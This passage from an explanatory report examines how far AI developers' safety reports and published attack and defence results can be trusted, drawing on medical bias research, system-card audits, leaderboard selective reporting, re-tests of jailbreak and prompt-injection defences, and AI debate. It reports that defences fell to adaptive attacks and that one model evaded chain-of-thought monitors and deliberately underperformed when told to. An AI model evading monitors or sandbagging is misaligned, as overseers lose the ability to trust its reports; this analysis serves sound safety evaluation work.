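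The difference went the other way in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses. Dragioti and colleagues found that the effect was not significant for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common therapy in the sample, or in trials that checked whether therapists were delivering the therapy as intended.

Some researchers argue that the inventors of a therapy get better results because they deliver it better, in which case the larger effect is real. The finding about checks does not settle this, because checks could either restrain a biased researcher or bring other people's therapists up to the inventor's standard.

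Psychotherapy trials also sometimes compare the researchers' preferred treatment with a weak version of its rival. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* reviews trials of humanistic therapy against other therapies. Many of the researchers preferred the other therapy, and many of the humanistic treatments were not genuine versions of humanistic therapy. The review attributes allegiance to people's ordinary belief in their own ideas, not to a deliberate attempt to skew results. As one remedy, it describes having proponents of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

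People can also distort evidence to serve a cause they think is righteous, which nutrition researchers call white hat bias. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* notes that earlier work identified it in research on obesity, sweeteners and breastfeeding. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* suggests that academics who side with the food industry risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees, but describes its explanations as guesswork. The evidence for white hat bias seems to be mostly examples, so it is much weaker than the evidence on sponsorship.

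Academic researchers sometimes report larger effects than industry does. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this in animal research on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 other studies.

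### How far the comparison with AI goes

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had a complete list. No public body is known to have a comparable list of an AI developer's red-teaming runs. Oostrom could compare sponsors because fluoxetine is the same molecule in every trial, whereas a developer can change a chatbot's training, instructions or filters between tests. Psychiatrists also largely agree on what to measure, which for antidepressants is usually the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half in about eight weeks. By contrast, many of the red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed did not define harm.

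Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial, so few companies would run one five times to get a good result. Sending another 300 prompts to a chatbot costs very little, so it is easier to repeat a test without reporting every run. The low cost also makes it easier for outsiders to check a result, if they have access to the same model.

The best medical figures concern benefits, while system cards mostly report harms. The Cochrane review had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval for its ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report favourable results less often than other studies or much more often. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work which found that journal articles on antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely and in conflict with the FDA's information. That is closer to a developer writing about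 its own model's failures, but it covers only one class of drug.

Some lessons from medicine also apply to AI testing. A well-run test can be part of a misleading record if other tests are missing, so good methods in a system card do not show that the card is complete. Any product looks better against a weak competitor, and so does an AI attack when its inventors give the rival method fewer tries, as in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. Readers of medical or AI reports should also look at the numbers before the conclusions.

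The findings on control and allegiance are only suggestive for AI. Developers usually design, run, analyse and report their own tests, the kind of control that was associated with exaggeration in the 2023 analysis by Nejstgaard and colleagues. A researcher who invents a method of overseeing AI, writes its instructions and trains its users is in much the same position as the inventor of a therapy who trains the therapists.

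The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI. Even within medicine, the estimate depends on the field, the comparison, and whether the researchers could see the unpublished trials, so a reader has no basis for marking down a developer's safety figures by 12%, 27% or 49%.

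## What do AI developers' own safety reports leave out?

Readers can compare a developer's report with a list of what it should contain, even if they cannot quantify the developer's bias. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) but not red teaming, and it assesses the report rather than the underlying test.

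STREAM has 28 questions in six groups. A developer should explain which threat a test is about, what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what a typical test question looks like. It should say how many questions are on the test, how people or programs graded the answers, and which exact model version and safeguards were used. It should also report the uncertainty in the score, the number of runs, and how human experts did on the same test. The last group covers the conclusions, including what evidence would have changed them, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. Some questions are alternatives, such as those on human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

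In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus more on the circumstances of a test. They drew nine items from 25 earlier papers, then scored 20 evaluation reports on them. The reports dated from 2023 to 2025, and some were by developers and others by outside testers. Each report got 2 for a full account of an item, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
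|---|---|
| Limits on what the findings support | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Why they chose those methods | 1.10 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| What they assumed | about 0.6 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| How someone selected and paid them | 0.15 |

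The bottom two rows are the most relevant to bias. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on how the testers were selected and paid. The three that gave any came from developers (Cohere and Google), while every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. A zero means that a report left this information out and is not evidence of misconduct.

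### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM in October 2025. These cards were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three settled disagreements together. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

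Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one card, and 8 of those were met in full. No card met the other 7. But the good practices were scattered across different tests. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google met 5 of 19.

None of the cards gave an example question. For instance, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

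All three also lacked a full description of elicitation, which is how testers try to get a model's best performance. It includes the wording of prompts, the software tools around the model, the number of attempts and the computing time. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model gets a low score. OpenAI acknowledged in its o3 card that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but without the elicitation details, readers can't judge how much more it might be able to do.

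The developers also did not state what combination of results would have led them to a higher risk rating. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained how it would combine the results into a rating. Without a rule set in advance, a developer can see a worrying score and then decide that it does not justify a higher rating.

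Some omissions affect how readers would interpret the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. The expert scores came from papers that were already public, so Google could have included them without revealing confidential information or running another test.

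OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory problems in virology, using multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no more capable. SecureBio, the group that developed the test, later gave both models a harder format in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after OpenAI's system card had appeared, so this is not evidence that OpenAI picked the easier one to hide progress. On another test, OpenAI made the format harder and explained the change clearly.

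Reed and colleagues have their own stake, since all three helped write STREAM and want developers to adopt it. They also judged the cards by a checklist that did not exist when the companies wrote them. But they published a rationale for every judgment, and by choosing unusually detailed cards they probably made the industry's reporting look better than it is. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

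### Results before and after safeguards

A test of a model's dangerous knowledge means little unless the reader knows whether safeguards were active. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents gets a low score even if it knows the answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025) that developers should report results both before and after applying safeguards. The first result indicates how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, and the second indicates how well the safeguards work.

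| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported, for an undefined "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, with little detail |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Not reported | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta stated only that it had not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actors' abilities from Llama 3.1.

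To show why both figures matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% of questions about dangerous chemistry correctly. But when the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests from someone building a weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.

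Their survey was already going out of date when they posted it. They described o3 as still awaiting a system card, although OpenAI had published one in April. According to OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its jailbreak tests (attempts to get round a model's refusals) on the model alone, without the classifiers and other defences used in production. Real attackers should therefore find it harder to succeed than the scores suggest. But the model had already been through safety training, so the scores do not show what it could do with no safeguards at all.

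The same tests handicap the older models. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts from automated attackers that it had instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it describes those models' lower scores as expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all attacks, independently of each other. If a tester collects only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on about 10%, although they are equally robust. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that it had not used in training, which helps show whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks but does not remove the older models' handicap. Astra also did better against attackers that adapted to its answers over several turns, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

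### Subjects that developers stopped covering

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues analysed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results without enough context, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

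Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They scored every release report they could find for the models on their list, giving a zero for each subject a report skipped. But they found third-party work by searching for evaluations of those subjects, and mostly kept peer-reviewed papers, so a paper on bias would not get a zero for omitting bias. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where readers can find information than of how candid each side is.

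Changes over time don't have that problem. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for environmental reporting, while the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Meta scored 3 on bias for its first two Llama models and at most 1 for Llama 3 and later models. But Meta still got full marks for environmental reporting on Llama 4, and the average for bias rose again in the last quarter of the study.

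Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who could remain anonymous. On environmental impact, one said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that the company played down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sales or other business measures, or if regulation required them. A few interviews cannot show how common these motives are, but people inside companies rarely admit to them.

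Other gaps had more mundane causes. Some interviewees knew of no good method for measuring the relevant effects. One nonprofit developer rented computing power from a company that would not disclose even the data centre's postcode, which made the environmental impact hard to estimate.

### Why a result may be missing

A developer that reports no result may not have run the test, may have kept the result back for convenience, or may have withheld details because publishing them would help someone do harm. Readers should treat these cases differently, because a test that nobody ran provides no evidence about the model, a result kept back for convenience is probably bad news, and an honest report may leave out dangerous details.

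Readers often cannot tell whether a developer left out results or had none to report. For example, Anthropic reported no results with safeguards for Claude 3.5.

Developers have good reason to withhold findings that would be dangerous to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six early red-teaming exercises, on models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three. In one case they released all 38,961 attacks, but elsewhere they withheld details they considered too sensitive, for example because the details concerned national security or a model already available to the public.

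Danger doesn't explain every omission, however. No organiser gave the complete cost of an exercise, although Feffer and colleagues considered this fairly safe to publish and useful to outsiders deciding whether they could afford to do the same. The reports often lacked enough detail to show whether the developer had fixed the problems. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, so the teams may have done more than they reported.

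Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting adversarial tests. Several groups, including governments, have since written one. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to disclose their methods, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. It also advises them to withhold dangerous material, attack techniques, and test questions that developers might later use in training. Neither ISED's minimum list nor STREAM includes costs, although Staufer and colleagues include funding among the resources a report should describe.

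The law has changed too, but the changes mainly concern developers' safety policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own rules (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to give regulators similar frameworks. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so readers still need the test report to find out what happened.

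McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the system card that it has seen them. But that body can vouch only for what the developer shows it, so unreported runs would stay hidden. Reed and colleagues add that a developer could publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Most of the numbers need no such protection. An attacker learns very little from knowing that 12 of 300 attempts succeeded, so a developer that says the count is too dangerous to publish should have to explain why.

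### Twenty-seven private variants

The best documented case of developers choosing which results to publish comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety test. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many unreleased variants there and publish the score of only one. On the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested just before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

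The researchers did not see the scores of those variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained, or even show that it published the highest score. They estimated the possible gain in other ways, including a simulation in which the best of several variants scored well above the average. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

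They also tested the leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators point out that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. They say the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' scores. They attribute the difference between the two identical copies to noise, since the margins of error overlapped. By LMArena's own analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains only about 11 points, and this advantage disappears as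 new users vote on the published model.

LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer exploits that noise when it picks the best of many scores. The two copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and their scores just as uncertain, the best score would have been about 20 points too high through luck alone. More votes per variant would shrink that figure, which may be why LMArena's estimate is lower. New votes after release would also correct the score, but it would still be too high on launch day, when press and customers are paying attention.

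LMArena also argues that the purpose of a good benchmark is to find the best variant. This is fair if the variants really differ, but Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed customers would get the version on the leaderboard. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that LMArena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped people judge how well each company was doing.

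Both sides had something at stake. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four, on the main leaderboard only, and say these were part of their experiments. LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 for Meta. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

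McCaslin and colleagues cite this case and warn that safety results could be reported just as selectively. Selective reporting would be easier for a developer testing safety in-house, since no leaderboard operator would have a record of the other 26 variants.

### Admissions that cost the developer something

Developers also publish findings that they would probably rather not have made. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI monitors this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught,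 and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI would have had little reason to report this finding unless it were true, so the likelihood ratio is high and the finding is more credible than a favourable claim. But the company could still have chosen how much to reveal, and it might have expected outsiders to discover the problem anyway, as they can when they investigate an incident. It also softened the finding by adding that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

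OpenAI's announcement that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability is a less clear example. Under the company's own rules, that rating brings extra safeguards and costs. But it also means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which would make it more attractive to some customers.

Five of the seven main points in the overview describe improvements or added protection. An admission isn't evidence for the claims around it, though it may make readers trust them. In this case, the admission weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could have come from Astra revealing less about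 what it was doing.

OpenAI has since partly acknowledged this. Six days after the release, it revised the system card to stress that its measure of how often Astra thinks about being graded or monitored counts only what the model writes in its chain of thought. It also expanded its warnings that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model reliable and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring, and it removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. Two weeks later, it corrected some health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. A public log records all these changes, but anyone who read the card only on the day of release would have missed them.

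## Do claims about attacks and defences hold up when other teams repeat the tests?

Researchers who publish a defence often release its code, so others can attack it and compare their results with the published ones. In three large re-tests between 2018 and 2025, attacks at least partly defeated 32 of the 34 defences tested.

### Defences that other teams attacked

The first two re-tests concerned programs that recognise images. An attacker can make such a program mistake a dog for a truck by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and many researchers have proposed ways to stop this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system but had no mathematical proof. They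 kept to the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Six defences failed completely and one partly. Four ended with 0% accuracy on the altered images.

People with a stake in a defence can test it properly. One claim that held up came from Madry and colleagues, whose program still recognised 47% of the altered images. Their paper had already included every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting defences that only appear robust.

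Over the next two years, testing seemed to improve a great deal. In 2017 almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat one particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 of the recent top-conference defences they tested. Most offered no more protection than having no defence.

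The re-testers needed no new techniques for this. Defenders had often tested their own defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten someone else's, without working out how to adapt it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier re-testers were partly to blame, because they had usually published only the attack that worked, not how they found it or what they had tried before. If so, attackers' selective reporting had left defenders with a poor idea of what a serious attempt involves.

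By 2025 attention had moved to chatbots and AI agents. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email). For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the re-test, most of the rates were above 90%.

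| Type of defence | Defences | Attack success rate in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
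| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time, MELON 76% to 95% |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the rows are not comparable with one another, but comparing the old and new figures for one defence is useful. The Meta SecAlign paper reported that a fixed, public set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the re-test reached 96% in the same setting. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues produced both figures themselves. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

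The reported near-zero rates may be exactly what the researchers found. But if nearly every defence, good or bad, scores close to zero against old attacks, such a score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers can learn almost nothing from it about how the defence would fare against new attacks.

The re-tests can't show whether the authors were biased, because honest mistakes in attacking their own defences would also make those defences look stronger. A weak attack can make a defence look better than it is, but never worse. A stake in the result probably adds to the problem by giving authors a reason to stop trying once the defence looks strong. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence's inventor is often best placed to find its weaknesses, and recommend spending some time trying to break it by hand.

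### Attacks that produced useless answers

In the early years of chatbots, some inventors of attacks reported high success rates because they counted useless answers as successes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The original paper had printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly's team repeated the attack and read the answers in full, they found none that anyone could use, and most were vacuous or incoherent.

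They then had five people rate 1,361 answers obtained with 17 attacks, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and compared these ratings with those of automated scorers. The crudest method, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. On one model, it also tended to rank the attacks that people found least effective near the top. Four other scorers overstated the harm by 0.15 to 0.35, while one, from OpenAI, understated it.

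Souly and colleagues also ran 37 attacks on three models, using their own scorer, which rewards specific and convincing answers. Most attacks scored well below what their inventors had claimed, partly because attacks that make a model more willing to answer also tend to make it less competent. When the researchers applied the same attacks to harmless exam questions, GPT-4o's scores fell most under the attacks that were best at preventing refusals.

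Souly's team was promoting its own scorer, so it had an interest in finding fault with the others. But another group's scorer, HarmBench, agreed with the human ratings almost as well, and the team found that a few attacks worked very well. Choosing the best of the 37 attacks for each request produced nearly perfect scores on all three models. Most of the individual attacks were weaker than claimed, but someone willing to try them all could still break the models easily.

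Later papers describe the same scoring problem. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) again found that attacks commonly fail because the answers are unhelpful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that false successes inflate the attack success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model for each attack. One attack, which relies on translation, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but in 4 (2.7%) when an LLM judge assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing. The change of rule moved it from first of the eight to last. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 were merely the request translated back into English.

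Nguyen and colleagues did not try to reproduce the inventors' published scores and had not checked their judge against human ratings. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) is closer to a direct replication because it rebuilt published attacks and compared their success rates with the reported ones. For the six attacks that fell furthest short of their reported rates, the average gap was 16.2 percentage points at first and 7.6 after the team refined its versions.

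If replicators work harder on results that fall short than on those that come out too high, their figures move towards the published ones. There was a good reason for the extra work, though. Small mismatches in formatting or in how a program retries can noticeably weaken an attack, so a low figure may be the replicator's fault. The same applies to the 37 attacks that Souly's team ran. But a faithful replication also repeats the original scoring, so an attack can match its published rate and still yield little of use to a criminal.

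An attack's inventors can also reply that they never claimed it would produce usable instructions. Getting past a refusal is a failure of the safeguard even if the model then gives a nonsensical answer, and a more capable model might give a usable one. Wan and colleagues treat whether the model complies and whether its answer is harmful as separate questions, and ask researchers to state which one they are measuring. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell which one a reported 96% refers to.

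### Why rates from different papers rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same thing and each does so accurately. Red-teaming papers often break the first condition by giving one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The term "attack success rate" obscures the problem, because the figure usually counts the requests that eventually got a harmful answer, however many attempts that took.

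Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving full instructions each time it receives a harmful request, and another 6% chance of giving a useless answer that isn't a refusal. Even if nobody changes the chatbot, its attack success rate depends on the number of tries and on what counts as a success.

| Tries per request | Only full instructions count | Anything but a refusal counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
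| 20 | 33% | 81% |
| 50 | 64% | 98% |

A team proposing a defence could truthfully report the 2%, and a team proposing an attack could report the 98%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so real rates would climb less smoothly than this, but the effect also appears in real tests. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to an older model from Meta, without any attack, and it refused all of them. When they sent each request 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and half got an answer that the stricter judge accepted.

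The number of tries allowed can also change which attack does better. In the main experiment, one attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and beat a second attack, which got only one, by 32 percentage points. When both could collect five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

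All the figures in the table are correct. If the attacker can retry freely 50 times, the bottom row describes the danger better than the top row. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the attacker and the standard of success before they measure anything. They also suggest that any attack allowed many tries should have to beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

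Their second condition can fail even if the number of tries and the rule for success are the same. In one of their examples, two systems each fail on half of all requests, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge misses more of the first system's failures and raises more false alarms about the second, so on average it reports a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

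Large differences are more likely to survive such problems. When Wan and colleagues compared two attacks of very different strength, all eight of their scorers ranked the same attack as stronger, but the measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The rise from 2% to 96% for Meta SecAlign is too large for a slightly generous judge to explain, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. When a paper compares its own 60% success rate with a rival's 50% measured in a different laboratory, the difference is very weak evidence that the paper's method is better.

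### Instructions to the testers

Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises, has since studied how much the instructions telling red-teamers what to look for matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers and the rest automated. Some instructions were a single sentence and others ran to more than 500 words. Some never stated what would count as harmful. Some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

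The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same AI attacker used each version to prepare 100 attacks, which it tried on five models. A single LLM judge scored the 20,812 usable answers.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). Medium-length instructions were less successful than short or long ones. On the largest of the five models, naming a narrower kind of physical harm lowered the success rate to about 5%, from 13.9% for physical harm in general, probably because the model's safeguards against specific dangerous requests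 are stricter.

The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and the choice of model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. A report that found few harms of a certain kind may therefore reflect what its testers were told to look for almost as much as which model they tested. A developer who wanted a low success rate could define the harm carefully and leave out the examples, and an outsider would probably see this as good practice. The study did not examine whether developers do this on purpose.

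The study's examples and definitions varied only between the five original documents, so the effects attributed to them may come from some other difference between those documents. The attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording, although the main patterns recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker. Feffer and colleagues' claim that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions behind it seems too strong. Across all five models, the largest difference they found was about seven percentage points, while a change of scoring rule moved the rate for the translation attack by 93 points.

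### What the re-testers gain

A paper that reports breaking 12 defences attracts more notice than one that reports they held, and a team that fails to break a defence may never write up the attempt. If that happens often, re-testers will seem more successful than they are. This bias is less likely in the early re-tests, because Athalye's team covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria, and Tramèr's team says it did not choose which evaluations to present based on their results. Nasr's team picked its 12 defences to represent a range of techniques, which leaves more room for selection bias.

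The three re-tests are also less independent than they look. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two. People who have broken many defences have a reason to expect, and perhaps to want, the next one to break. Several of the 2025 authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have safeguards to promote. But one defence they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product, and Google's employees gained nothing obvious by reporting the failure.

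A tester's interest in the outcome matters less when the other side can check the result. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all 13 defences and offered them code or altered images to verify the attacks. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. A demonstrated failure is strong evidence even when the tester hoped for it. Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

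The success rates are more open to dispute, because re-testers may have advantages that real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and assumed plenty of computing power. Their attacker could also see how confident each filter was that something was wrong. They wanted to know whether anyone could beat a defence, not what resources it would take. Their attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without inside knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of how it worked.

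They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences with limited information. In the scenarios where they compared the two approaches, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. The 100% means that at least one contestant got through in every scenario, so it is more like the bottom row of the table above than the top one. A lone attacker would do worse, but the collective figure is still the one to worry about if the winner can post the method online.

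A defence that fails against determined attackers may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose a company faces 10,000 attempts, of which 9,900 use old prompts copied from the internet and 100 come from people who adapt to the defence. If the defence lets through 1% of the first group and 95% of the second, 99 copied prompts and 95 adapted attempts will succeed. If half of the copied prompts would have worked without the defence, it prevents about 4,850 successes. Its developers could fairly claim that it greatly reduces casual misuse, but not that it is robust, because it stops only five of the 100 attempts by the people most likely to do serious damage.

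## How dependable are published results on AI debate?

Three researchers at OpenAI first proposed supervising AI through debate in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In their version, two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks one winner, the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game many times.

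The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about passports, but each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

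Debate could also let a judge settle questions too large to check directly. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and the judge can only do sums and check whether one number at a time is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test, so Bob can't win if Alice's total was right.

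Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers have a short proof. They call this an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether lies are harder to defend before human judges. In their experiment, a program judged images of handwritten digits. When competing AI debaters chose which six pixels the program could see, its accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

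### A single adviser as the comparison

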